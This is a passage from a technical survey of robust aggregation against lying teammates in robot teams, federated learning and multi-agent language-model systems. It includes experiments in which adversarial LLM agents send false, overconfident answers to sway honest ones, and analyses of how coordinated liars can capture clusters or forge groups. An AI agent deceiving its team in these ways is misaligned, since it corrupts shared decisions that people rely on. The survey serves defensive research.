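More recent work generally confirms that nearest-neighbour mixing is the stronger of the two methods, and that both weaken as liars become more common. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes it as more robust than bucketing but more computationally demanding. The receiver must compare every pair of messages, which means 28 comparisons for eight senders and about 500,000 for 1,000. Krum requires a similar amount of computation. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour mixing in a scheme to protect the privacy of workers' gradients.

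Erbani and colleagues tested both methods with up to eight attackers among 17 workers. They set the bucket size to n/(2f), rounded down. With six or eight attackers this gives a size of one, so bucketing does nothing.

They also proposed making the gradients more alike before workers send them. Suppose that one worker has many pictures of shoes and another has few. Each worker multiplies the training error on a picture by

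(share of that class in an agreed target) / (share of that class in the worker's own data)

Both workers then compute gradients roughly as if they held shoes in the same proportion. The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, when the workers' data is very unequal. Each figure is an average over four robust rules, five attacks and all of training.

| Attackers among 17 | Robust rule alone | Bucketing | Nearest-neighbour mixing | Reweighted errors | Reweighting and nearest-neighbour mixing |
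|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 75.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 | 60.3% | 67.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 41.2% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 30.5% | 42.3% | 48.8% |

Mixing was enough when there were two attackers, but with six the combination was almost 20 points better. If the server calculates the agreed target from the class shares that workers report, attackers can also lie about their shares. When they lied in the most distorting way, the combination still reached 69.3% with six attackers and 38.9% with eight. Reweighting also can't supply a class that a worker has never seen, so workers with one class each would still send very different gradients.

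Allouah and colleagues also found a limit to nearest-neighbour mixing in that extreme case. Ten honest workers each held digits of a single class, and between one and nine attackers reversed their gradients. Even after mixing, the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the team. They attribute this to their theorem that differences between honest workers lower the share of attackers any algorithm can tolerate. In their analysis, nearest-neighbour mixing does not reach even that lowered limit, but below its own limit its error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

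Two papers address these weaknesses. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) warns that mixing can reduce the number of attackers a robust rule withstands, and recommends nearest-neighbour mixing only when attackers are few. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats the method as a simulation in which the server computes what each worker would hold after one round of cautious averaging with the others. Using other rules for that round gives mixing steps with tighter guarantees.

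### When an average of messages means something

Mixing brings the median closer to the mean, so it helps only if the mean is useful. For model updates, the mean is useful because the average of the honest gradients is the gradient of the team's average loss, and a step against it improves the model for the team as a whole. Even when two workers' gradients are very different, stepping against their average reduces their combined loss fastest.

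The average of "beam at 5 m" and "clear to 40 m" is 22.5 m, which describes no real place. The median returns 31.25 m after a lucky pairing and 35 m after nearest-neighbour mixing with f = 1. These values also blend two facts that the robot needed to keep separate, so they are no safer than the plain mean.

Learned message vectors may or may not remain usable after mixing, depending on how the team was trained. If the team trained with averaged messages, its policy has learned to act on averages, so mixed messages may work well. If the policy learned to pick out individual messages, a blend of two vectors may be unlike any input it received in training. A designer can check by running the team with plain averaging and no attacker. If averaging performs poorly, a method that makes the median behave more like an average is unlikely to do better.

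Lists of hazards written as 1s and 0s do have a meaningful average, which is the share of senders who reported each hazard. Suppose two of eight teammates report the beam and the receiver averages the messages in pairs. If the two reports fall in different pairs, the averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their median is 0.25. A lone liar can raise only one average above zero, which leaves the median at zero. When f = 1, the receiver could therefore treat any median above zero as a genuine warning, but it would miss the beam whenever the two reports shared a pair. The earlier rule of accepting any hazard with at least f + 1 reports gives the same protection without depending on the shuffle.

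## Grouping senders by cluster or role

The receiver groups senders whose honest messages should agree, applies a median-type rule within each group, and passes on one result per group instead of one for the whole team. This keeps a report of a beam separate from reports of a clear aisle, whereas mixing blends them.

In the aisle, the six teammates who report 40 m would form one group and the two who report 5 m another. The group medians are 40 m and 5 m, so the report of the beam survives. It would also survive if both senders had invented the beam, because grouping stops the majority from overruling the minority but includes no check on whether the minority is honest.

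A receiver can group senders by clustering messages that lie close together. This requires no prior knowledge of the team, but a sender can choose its group by choosing what to send. Alternatively, the designer can fix the groups in advance by role, sensor or position, for example by grouping senders who can see the same place. A sender can't leave such a group by changing its message, but the receiver has to know that each sender's group label is correct.

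### An honest majority in every group

A median over eight senders can tolerate three liars. If the designer splits the senders into groups of five and three, the smaller group's median can tolerate only one. Two liars in that group control its result, and the honest members of the other group can't help because their messages don't enter that median.

| Group sizes | Liars each group tolerates | Liars the team tolerates wherever they are |
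|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 |

The last row is the aisle. If one of the two witnesses reports 5 m and the other lies and reports 4,000 m, the median of their reports is 2,002.5 m.

An attacker who can't choose which teammates to compromise is less likely to control a group. With groups of five and three, two liars placed at random both land in the smaller group, and so control it, 11% of the time. Three liars placed at random control one of the groups 46% of the time, although a single median over all eight messages would withstand them.

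Every group needs at least 2f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, because the liars could all be in the same group. With f = 2, two groups need ten senders in total and three groups need fifteen. Each fact also needed 2f + 1 witnesses without grouping, so grouping protects rare information only if enough senders hold it.

### Clustering when some senders lie

Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, combined clustering with robust aggregation for machines that hold different kinds of data. One of their examples is phones whose owners read about politics, sport or fashion. A single model would suit none of these readers well, so the method learns one model per cluster:

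1. Each machine fits a model to its own data and sends it to a server.
2. The server sorts the models into K clusters.
3. The machines in each cluster train one model together, and the server combines their gradients with a trimmed mean.

If every machine has plenty of data, the server can link models that are closer together than some threshold. Otherwise it uses a robust variant of K-means. Ordinary K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats, so a dishonest machine's model can drag a centre away if it is far from the rest. The robust variant finds the geometric median of each cluster and moves the centre to the average of only the points within a set distance of that median.

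The guarantee requires M > f in every cluster, where M is the number of honest machines in the cluster and f is the number of liars in the whole team. All the liars have to count because they might all join the same cluster. For K clusters with equal numbers of honest machines, the condition becomes

f/n < 1/(K + 1)

so with four clusters, fewer than a fifth of the machines can be adversarial. When the clusters are far enough apart, the error of a cluster's model is then at most proportional, ignoring logarithms, to

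f/(M + f) × d/√N + d/√(N × M)

where N is the number of examples on each machine and d the number of model parameters. The first term is the liars' effect and the second is the usual error from having limited data.

The robust K-means step also needs a reasonably accurate starting assignment. The share of liars it is proved to tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is a serious restriction for long learned vectors. Ghosh and colleagues also analysed a different filter that tolerates up to one liar in 16 for any d, but only with two symmetric clusters.

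In simulations with 100 machines and five clusters, 60% of the honest machines started in the correct cluster. Ordinary K-means still had 40% in the wrong cluster at the end, while the robust version quickly reduced that share. The final models' error was at least 53% higher with ordinary K-means than with the robust version.

They also tested the method on Yahoo search data with four clusters and about 30% adversarial machines, which is more than the theorem allows for four clusters. The error was 0.125 with robust clustering and a trimmed mean, less than half the 0.256 with ordinary clustering and averaging. The 80 adversarial machines outnumbered the honest members of at least one cluster and could have taken it over by coordinating. However, each one sent a model with random errors, so the test shows only that the method can handle scattered outliers, not a coordinated takeover.

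Later methods let machines change cluster during training. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) alternates between estimating each machine's cluster and improving the clusters' models with a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. In *EBS-CFL* (2025), a clustered method with a built-in defence was more accurate under attack than plain clustering, so clustering is not enough by itself.

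Choosing a distance threshold involves the same trade-off inside a cluster as in a whole team. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) analyses a method that keeps any gradient within a set radius of a cluster's estimated centre and replaces any gradient further away with the centre. Liars do the most damage by sending gradients just inside the radius.

### Pooling what similar machines learn

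Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*, apply robust clustering to machines, such as drones or vehicles, that are learning to control themselves. Each machine's next state is a linear function of its current state and its control input, plus noise, but the machine doesn't know the coefficients. Its regret is the extra cost it incurs compared with a controller designed for the true coefficients. Over T steps, the regret of a machine that learns alone grows in proportion to √(dT), where d here depends on how many state variables and controls it has. Machines with similar dynamics can do better by pooling what they learn, as follows:

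1. Each machine runs its current controller with small random variations and records what happens.
2. The server sends out the current model of every cluster. Each machine finds the model that best predicts its own recording and joins that cluster.
3. Each machine uses its recording to compute a correction to the model, and the server combines the corrections within each cluster using a robust rule. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat several times.
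4. Each machine designs a new controller as if its cluster's model were exact. It runs this controller for about twice as long as the last one, and the whole process starts again.

The analysis describes a robust rule by a coefficient λ. The rule's result must lie within λ times the largest difference between any two honest messages from the honest mean. If a cluster has m honest members and they are in the majority, the expected regret of each is at most, leaving out constants and smaller terms,

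√(dT/m) + λ√(dT) + (1 + λ)² × ε² × T + the cost of machines joining the wrong cluster

where ε is the largest difference between the true coefficients of honest machines in the same cluster. The cost of wrong assignments falls exponentially as the machines collect more data before they first choose a cluster.

The first term shows that pooling divides a lone machine's regret by √m. The second shows how much of that benefit liars can undo. Like κ, λ shrinks as the share of liars falls for the trimmed mean, but not for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians. With those medians, adding honest machines eventually stops improving the bound unless the server mixes the messages first.

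The term with ε grows in proportion to T, while the first two grow only with the square root of T. In a long enough run, differences between honest senders in the cluster therefore dominate the bound, even if nobody lies. Clustering reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

The experiments simulated wheeled robots in three clusters that differed in speed and heading. Each adversarial robot altered its data so that 60% of the signal matched another cluster's model. With 20 robots per cluster and up to about a third of them adversarial (the main text and the appendix give different shares), regret still grew more slowly than time. In a separate test with 50 per cluster, the trimmed mean had slightly lower regret than the geometric median, as expected from its smaller λ. Adding similar but not identical robots improved the estimates only up to a point, consistent with the ε term.

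The experiment chose the adversarial robots at random, so they spread out over the clusters. Even with random selection, a small cluster can lose its honest majority by chance. If each robot has a 35% chance of being adversarial, this happens to a cluster of 20 with probability 12%, and to at least one of three such clusters with probability 32%.

### When a liar chooses its group

In this method, each machine chooses its own cluster and reports it to the server. An honest machine chooses the cluster whose model fits its recording, but a dishonest machine can report any cluster. The server receives only the machine's choice and its correction, so it can't check them against the recording.

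Suppose 21 of the 60 robots are adversarial and the other 39 are divided evenly among the three clusters. If the adversarial robots also spread out evenly, each cluster has seven of them among its 20 members and keeps an honest majority. If they all claim the same cluster, they outnumber its honest members 21 to 13. With only nine adversarial robots, every cluster would keep an honest majority even if all nine joined the same one, giving it 26 members. However, for this share of adversarial robots, the trimming in the experiment removes a fifth of the values from each end. In a cluster of 26, that is only five from each end, so at least four false values could survive.

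Fallah and colleagues assume an honest majority in every cluster and leave misreported membership to future work. They suggest either more robust clustering methods or random assignments during an initial clustering phase, which would keep liars from concentrating in one cluster. Random assignment would help only until machines start choosing their own clusters. A more robust clustering method could reject a liar whose corrections don't resemble those of its claimed cluster, but the liar could then make its corrections look typical enough to stay in.

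Liars can also invent a group. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, study data in which outliers may outnumber the members of some genuine groups. The outliers can form false groups that look exactly like small genuine ones, so any method that recovers every genuine group must also return some false ones. If there are K genuine groups, the list of results may need at least

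K + (share of outliers) / (share of the smallest genuine group)

entries. Suppose ten of 20 senders honestly report 40 m, two honestly report 5 m, and eight are liars. The liars can form four pairs, each reporting a different distance, so the receiver may need a list of six distances to be sure of including both honest ones.

The paper's algorithm keeps the list close to this minimum length. As a parameter, it requires only the smallest share of the data that a genuine group may have, not the number of outliers. The earlier rule, which requires f + 1 matching reports, would exclude groups made up entirely of liars, but with f = 2 it would also exclude the two witnesses to the beam.

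### Groups fixed in advance

*Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses clusters that are known from the start. In its example market, each parent company is a cluster and its subsidiaries are the agents. Subsidiaries of the same company work together to minimise its average cost, while the companies compete.

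Each honest subsidiary estimates how the average cost of its company, or cluster, would change if any of the company's honest subsidiaries changed its decision. It exchanges these estimates with its neighbours in the company, drops the bᵢ highest and bᵢ lowest values in each coordinate, and averages the rest with its own, where bᵢ is the assumed maximum number of adversarial subsidiaries in company i. It must therefore receive values from at least 2bᵢ + 1 neighbours in its company. Trimming is appropriate because all the honest values are estimates of the same quantity. A separate filter for decisions across all the companies uses a limit for the whole network.

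Even when the groups are fixed, an honest agent may draw an unusual random sample, and its neighbours may then filter out its message, as Liu, Wen and colleagues point out. To reduce this risk, each agent uses the same sample to compute its gradient at both its current decision and an earlier reference point. It then subtracts the second gradient from the first and adds the exact average gradient at the reference point. This cancels much of the sample's noise, so honest messages in a cluster become more alike. The method assumes that agents can compute that exact average.

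Under further conditions on the network and on how quickly the market changes, they prove that regret grows more slowly than time. Their simulations are consistent with this, including one with 100 companies in clusters of 20, 55 and 25. However, that simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its stated settings put six adversarial agents in the largest cluster but set bᵢ to three.

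### What a role label adds

The distance between messages from two robots with different sensors may be meaningless. With role labels, the receiver knows which differences to expect, and so which messages it can compare. It can also use the labels to decide whose report counts on a given question. In the earlier factory example, the receiver would know from the labels that the seven cameras' low danger scores provide no evidence about the gas leak that the air sampler detected. Labels can also keep a general vote from overriding a specialist, such as the outvoted radiology agent.

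Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, built this into a system called HetNet, in which robots learn what to send. They put robots with similar states, actions and observations in the same class. Some classes may have no sensors and depend entirely on what their teammates report. A receiver combines messages as follows:

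1. Each sender encodes its observation as a short string of 0s and 1s, using an encoder for its class.
2. The receiver decodes the messages into vectors that its own policy can use.
3. Within each class of senders, it takes a weighted average, with weights that it has learned to assign and that add up to 1.
4. It adds the class averages to its own encoded observation and chooses an action.

If a receiver in the factory averaged all eight messages equally, the air sampler's message would have one eighth of the weight. In HetNet, the air sampler is the only member of its class, so its message has all the weight in that class's average, however many cameras there are. A dishonest teammate that is alone in its class also has all the weight in its class's average.

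A designer could replace the weighted average in step 3 with a trimmed mean or a median. Each class would then need at least three members to tolerate one liar. In Seraj and colleagues' example of a team with two ground vehicles and three aerial vehicles, the aerial class could tolerate one liar and the ground class none.

No published experiment seems to test role-aware robust aggregation against lying teammates. HetNet's tests cover imperfect communication channels. With strong random noise in the messages, the team did only 4.57% worse than with a perfect channel, but random noise isn't chosen to do the most harm, as a trained adversary's messages are. The case for using roles against liars therefore rests on results from distributed training and control, and on the arithmetic of small groups.

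### Who certifies the label

A role label protects the team only if a liar can't choose its own. If a compromised camera robot can call itself an air sampler, it and one other liar can form a majority in a small class. A similar problem arises when language models report how confident they are in their answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier method for assuming that liars report their confidence honestly. In its own method, the receiver calculates confidence instead.

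When a robot's role depends on its sensors or other fixed equipment, the installer is the natural party to certify that role. The installer can give each robot its own secret key and record which sensors it carries. The robot uses the key to attach a cryptographic tag to each message, and the receiver checks the tag and looks up the robot's role. A robot's position changes too often to certify this way, so a receiver that groups teammates by position needs a current and trustworthy source of their locations.

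*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tests such tags in teams of language models. Each specialist reads different evidence and sends a coordinator a short text and a large block of its internal working memory. The tag ties the sender's identity to the session, the text and the exact contents of the memory. Verification accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 that had been altered after being sent.

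A team's answer can depend on keeping the right specialist. For 10 of the 21 questions that these teams answered correctly, removing a particular specialist made the answer wrong.

A compromised specialist can still attach a valid tag to a false message. In the factory, certification would stop a camera robot from posing as an air sampler, but the real air sampler could still invent a leak or hide one. So the designer still needs an honest majority in each role.

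### Combining unlike reports

The clustered methods for training and control mostly don't have to combine the groups' results, because each machine uses only its own cluster's model. But a robot in the aisle has to act on every group's results.

As with single messages, the right way to combine the group results depends on what the robot needs to estimate. Weighting each group's result by its size gives the honest mean, 31.25 m, while taking the minimum gives the distance to the beam, 5 m. Taking the median of the group results can bring back the original problem. If the six uninformed teammates formed two groups of three, the results would be 40, 40 and 5 m, and their median would be 40 m.

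The choice between a weighted average and the minimum also determines what a liar gains by controlling a group. Suppose five honest teammates report 40 m, and two liars control a group of three and make its result 4,000 m. The weighted average rises to 1,525 m, while the minimum remains 40 m. If the liars make their group's result 0 m, the weighted average is 25 m, but the minimum is 0 m and the robot stops.

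A designer can limit this damage by deciding in advance what each role may change. The designer could let the air samplers raise a gas alarm but not cancel a camera's report of an obstacle. Liars who controlled the air samplers could then cause needless stops or hide a leak, but they couldn't make the robot ignore a beam that the cameras had seen.

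## Judging a message on evidence other than agreement

When only one teammate could make a report, a receiver cannot check it by grouping senders or comparing their fields of view. The receiver may have other evidence, such as its own observations, copies of the message that arrived by different routes or, in a team of language models, the argument behind an answer. Several methods use such evidence, so some of them can keep a lone report.

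### Weighting messages by what the receiver knows

ADMAC, which Yu and colleagues tested alongside the ablated message ensemble, weights each message using the receiver's own observation and memory. The receiver chooses an action as follows:

1. It updates its memory with its latest observation and computes a base score for each possible action.
2. For each message, it computes a further score for each action from the message and its own observation. These scores express how strongly the message favours each action.
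3. A separate network, the reliability estimator, takes the message, the observation and the memory, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.
4. The receiver adds everything up:

total score of an action = base score + sum over messages of (weight × message's score for that action)

It then converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, so actions with higher totals become more likely.

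Most networks blend all the messages before choosing an action, which makes it hard to limit the effect of any one message. In ADMAC, each message affects only its own term in the sum. Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight always increases the probability of the action it supports most and decreases the probability of the action it supports least.

Suppose a robot starts with a score of 1 for driving on and 0 for braking. Seven teammates report a clear aisle, and each report adds 0.2 to driving on. The eighth reports a beam, which adds 5 to braking. If every message has a weight of 1, the totals are 2.4 and 5, and the robot brakes with a probability of 93%, even though only one teammate reported the beam. If the estimator gives the eighth report a weight of one third, that probability falls to 32%. The estimator's weights therefore affect whether a single teammate can stop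 the robot, whether that teammate is honest or lying.

Sometimes the receiver has good reason to give a message a low weight. In an example from the paper, a message gives the location of a target, but the receiver has already searched there and found nothing.

### How the reliability estimator learns

Yu and colleagues first trained the team without any attacks. They then ran the trained team, replacing a third of its messages with random vectors and altering another third to make the best action less likely, though settings in the appendix imply a quarter of each. This gave them about 300,000 examples. They labelled a message reliable if it gave the best action a higher score than it gave the average action. The best action is the one the policy would most probably choose given the original messages.

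This rule counts a message as reliable if it favours the best action, whether or not the message is true. If the best action is to brake, a true report of the beam counts as reliable, but so does an invented report of a beam elsewhere in the aisle. The seven true reports of clear floor count as unreliable because they favour driving on. For a robot that only has to choose the right action, these labels may be more useful than labels for honesty.

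In the tests, an attacker altered each message with a fixed probability, either by adding random noise or by using one of three methods to search for a harmful message. In one experiment, this probability was 0.3. Each receiver got four messages, so at least two were altered in about 35% of steps. In those steps, a median would have had no honest majority.

That experiment compared teams using TarMAC, ADMAC without its estimator, the full ADMAC, and ADMAC with an ideal estimator that classified every message correctly. Splitting the decision into separate terms gave a little protection by itself in some cases. The trained estimator added much more, especially against the targeted attacks, and the ideal estimator did best. The trained version came closer to the ideal when it classified messages more accurately. The labelling rule therefore seems sound, and much of the remaining loss arises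 because the rule is hard to apply without knowing the best action in advance.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that when messages are likely to carry unique information, their reliability is hard to judge and ADMAC becomes less robust. A robot that can't see the beam's location has nothing in its observation or memory to compare with the report. The estimator can then do little better than output the share of similar training messages that were labeled "reliable". That share depends on how many false messages the designer put into the training data, which may be far more than the team will meet in use. The message from the only robot that saw the beam could therefore get a low weight even if every teammate is honest.

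The attacks also did not test the important case in which a compromised teammate tells a consistent false story over many steps, each part of which fits what the receiver has seen. The attacker chose each false message to do harm at that step, and the altered messages came from cooperative teammates.

### What relayed copies can show

A false report may come from a lying teammate, or from someone who alters an honest teammate's message on its way to the receiver. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the second problem by having agents pass on one another's messages. Their agents earn private rewards and exchange the parameters of their estimates so that the team can learn to maximise its average reward. At each step:

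1. Every agent sends its message to its neighbours.
2. Every agent forwards the messages it has just received to all its neighbours.
3. The receiver collects the copies of each sender's message, with at most one copy from each neighbour, and finds the version that occurs most often.
4. It accepts that version if at least r − f copies match, and averages the accepted messages with its own.

Here f is the largest number of transmissions that an attacker can alter in the whole network at each step. Two agents use each other's messages only if at least r separate routes of one or two links connect them, and r must be greater than 2f. At least r − f true copies then arrive, while the attacker can produce at most f matching forgeries, too few for the receiver to accept.

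With f = 1 and r = 3, a report of the beam might reach the robot directly and through two neighbours. If the attacker changes one copy to "clear for 40 m", two copies still contain the original report, and the robot accepts it. The robot does not compare the report with what other teammates say about the aisle, so it can accept a report from only one teammate, however unusual.

The network also has to meet two conditions. The pairs of agents with at least r routes must connect the whole team, and every other pair must have at most r − 2f − 1 routes. The second condition prevents an attacker from forging enough copies to make one agent accept another's message but not the reverse. A designer can check both conditions in time proportional to the cube of the number of agents. One network that meets them has r hubs, each linked to every other agent. For ten agents, this takes 24 of the 45 possible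 links when f = 1 and 35 when f = 2.

Lee and Panagou prove that if the estimates are linear functions of known features and some standard technical conditions hold, the estimates converge to exactly the values they would reach without an attack. Earlier methods based on the trimmed mean guarantee only that the estimates end up near those values. In a simulation, ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker added an offset to one or two messages at a time. The relaying team earned as much reward as a team that was not attacked, while teams using a trimmed mean or a projection method earned less. The simulated agents used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

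All these results assume that every agent is honest and that only the links are under attack. If the one teammate who can see the spot falsely reports a beam there, every copy of its message matches and the robot accepts the report. Matching copies, like the cryptographic tags that certify a sender's role, show what a sender sent but not whether it was true. They could help against a dishonest agent that sends different messages to different teammates, because the copies would disagree. The paper doesn't analyse this case.

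The comparison with the trimmed mean is also somewhat uneven. The trimmed mean was meant for teams with lying members and gives up some accuracy to guard against them, but this simulation had no lying members.

### Language models that score their neighbours' answers

A language model can often check a teammate's answer by working through the problem itself. Self-Anchored Consensus, the method in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, uses this ability in place of self-reported confidence:

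1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores them in the same way. The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently before giving a score.
3. It finds the answers that scored lower than its own and drops up to f of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It writes a new answer using the remaining ones and their scores, then repeats the process from step 2.

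This resembles the filter of LeBlanc and colleagues, except that the agents compare scores and discard only low ones. An unusual answer can survive if the receiver finds it convincing. With seven agents and six rounds, each question takes 91 calls to a language model.

In the main tests, each team had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, and f was 3 to cover the adversary and the weaker agents' honest errors. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the strong agents' accuracy rose from about 68% to between 71% and 72%, depending on the network. Under an earlier method that relied on self-reported confidence, their accuracy fell from about 69% to between 47% and 55%.

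A harder test used four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries on problems from HMMT-25, a mathematics competition. The honest agents initially answered every question correctly. After the discussion, they were right 93% of the time with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% of the time with the earlier method. Discussion lowered their accuracy under both methods, but much less with Self-Anchored Consensus.

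The attack in these tests was weak against Self-Anchored Consensus. The adversaries sent answers that a weaker model had given to other questions and claimed to be completely confident in them. The method ignores claimed confidence, and a model that has worked through the problem can often recognise an answer to a different one. The paper lists testing only this form of attack among its limitations.

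It also proves that a reliable agent with few enough unreliable neighbours keeps only answers that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. The proof concerns the scores the receiver assigns, so the receiver can still keep a false answer that it scores highly.

The paper also warns of the opposite error, in which an overconfident agent gives correct answers low scores and drops them. In the aisle example, a receiver might believe the aisle is clear and score that answer 0.8. It gives the same score to the six teammates who agree, but it can't check the two witnesses' reports of a beam, so it scores them 0.5, which the prompt defines as uncertain. With f = 2, it drops both reports, just as a trimmed mean would. If it recognised that it couldn't see the spot and scored its own answer 0.5 as well, it would keep them.

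### When to overturn a majority

The value of listening to a minority depends partly on how often minorities are right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three language models from different companies. The models separately answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, debated for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. This share ranged from 14% on a test of what pronouns refer to (WinoGrande) to 47% on a test of common sense (CommonsenseQA).

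He and colleagues then trained a classifier to decide when to overturn the vote, using 22 features of the debate. Some describe behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its position, offered new arguments or won endorsements from the others. Others are GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. They used a set of decision trees as the classifier because another language model might share the debaters' mistakes. The classifier estimates the probability that the minority is right and overturns the vote if this exceeds a threshold.

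The table compares this classifier with simpler ways of using the minority's answer.

| Method | Votes correctly overturned | Votes wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

Minority Sentinel was right 81% of the time when it intervened, but it recovered only 22% of the correct minorities. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points.

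The classifier's success also depended heavily on the type of question. On school mathematics problems, it recovered 11 of 16 correct minorities and wrongly overturned no votes. On CommonsenseQA, where minorities were right most often, it recovered only three of 54 and wrongly overturned two votes. An arithmetic mistake leaves visible signs in a debate, but two answers to a common-sense question may both sound reasonable.

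These scores count every wrong decision equally, but for a robot a crash is usually worse than a needless stop. At the rates in this study, always following the minority would be better than majority voting if ignoring a correct minority were more than about three times as harmful as following a wrong one (511/175 = 2.9). This calculation applies only to honest mistakes, since an attacker can create as many wrong minorities as its control of the team allows.

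He and colleagues did not test any attackers. However, in six of the nine votes that the classifier wrongly overturned, the mistaken minority behaved much like a correct one. It kept its position, seemed to argue independently or sounded confident, all of which a liar could do deliberately.

In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) found further evidence that the content of a disagreement helps show whether the majority is right. Five copies of one model answered 2,750 questions, and a simple statistical model estimated whether the majority was right from inputs that included the strength and novelty of the minority's arguments. On average over four benchmarks, a randomly chosen correct majority had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one 80.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% when the estimate used only the number of votes. Counting votes worked better on one benchmark. Jiang's method estimates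 confidence without changing the team's answer, and its tests also covered only honest error.

### Auditing the point where arguments diverge

A judge that reads several long arguments may miss the step on which they differ. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, therefore compare arguments step by step. Their system, AgentAuditor, works as follows:

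1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, which produces a tree. Agents share a path while they agree and branch off where they differ.
3. At each branching point, another language model, the auditor, reads the original problem, the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each branch. It chooses the branch with the better facts and logic.
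4. It continues along the chosen branch until it reaches an answer. It can also keep more than one branch open, in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, the correct answer came from a minority. The auditor rejected one branch that had mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another that had counted a person the problem didn't mention.

Auditors can also learn to favour whichever branch has the most supporters. To counter this, Yang and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, balanced so that popularity was a poor guide to correctness.

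The main experiments used teams of three small language models. AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting, averaged over four benchmarks and four ways of organising the team. The next table separates questions that the majority got right from those that only a minority got right.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
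|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model judges whole arguments | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, auditing loses 2.7% of the answers that the majority had right and recovers 65.4% of those that only a minority had right. It therefore beats voting if the answers that only a minority had right make up more than about 4% of the two groups combined. The figures for AMC, a set of competition problems, may rest on very few questions, since 91.7% and 81.8% match 11 out of 12 and 9 out of 11.

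Minority Sentinel recovered a similar share of correct minorities on GSM8K (69%), but the two studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. AgentAuditor's advantage over voting was also smaller on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, than on GSM8K. Both methods seem to work best where a reader can check the steps of an argument. AgentAuditor's advantage also shrank with stronger models. On GSM8K, it was only 0.4 to 0.7 points for teams of the strongest model tested, which already scored over 92% by voting.

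Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor only against honest mistakes. They warn that it may miss plausible but wrong evidence unless it can consult an outside source.

### What a judge needs to know

| Method | Evidence used | What happens to a sole witness | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMAC | Receiver's observation and memory | Can decide the action if the estimator gives it a high weight | Altered messages from cooperative teammates |
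| Two-hop relaying | Matching copies from different routes | Receiver accepts the report, true or false | Altered transmissions, no lying agents |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Receiver's own score for each answer | Receiver may drop a report it can't check | One attack, using answers to other questions |
| Minority Sentinel | Behaviour and arguments in a debate | Can win if it resembles past minorities that were right | None, honest error only |
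| AgentAuditor | Steps where arguments diverge | Can win if its reasoning looks sounder | None, honest error only |

Apart from relaying, these methods all depend on a judge that can tell a true message from a false one. In the language-model teams, every member reads the same question, so a judge could work out the answer itself or check the reasoning for mistakes. But a robot can't work out whether there is a beam in a place it has never seen.

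A simple calculation shows when the receiver's own evidence helps. Suppose 1% of aisles contain a beam, and only one teammate can see the relevant spot. It reports every real beam, but it also invents one in 2% of clear aisles. When it reports a beam, the probability that the beam is real is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 34%

Suppose the robot has a camera that covers the spot, detects 80% of real beams and gives a false alarm in 5% of clear aisles. If the camera also detects a beam, the probability that the report is true rises from 34% to 89%. If it detects nothing, the probability falls to about 10%. But if a shelf blocks the camera's view, the camera shows no beam whether or not one is there, and the probability stays at 34%. A more sophisticated estimator can't improve on this unless it finds other information that is more likely when the report is true.

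For a robot, 34% may be reason enough to slow down. But calculating the figure requires knowing how often the teammate lies, and an attacker can change its behaviour after the designer has measured that rate.

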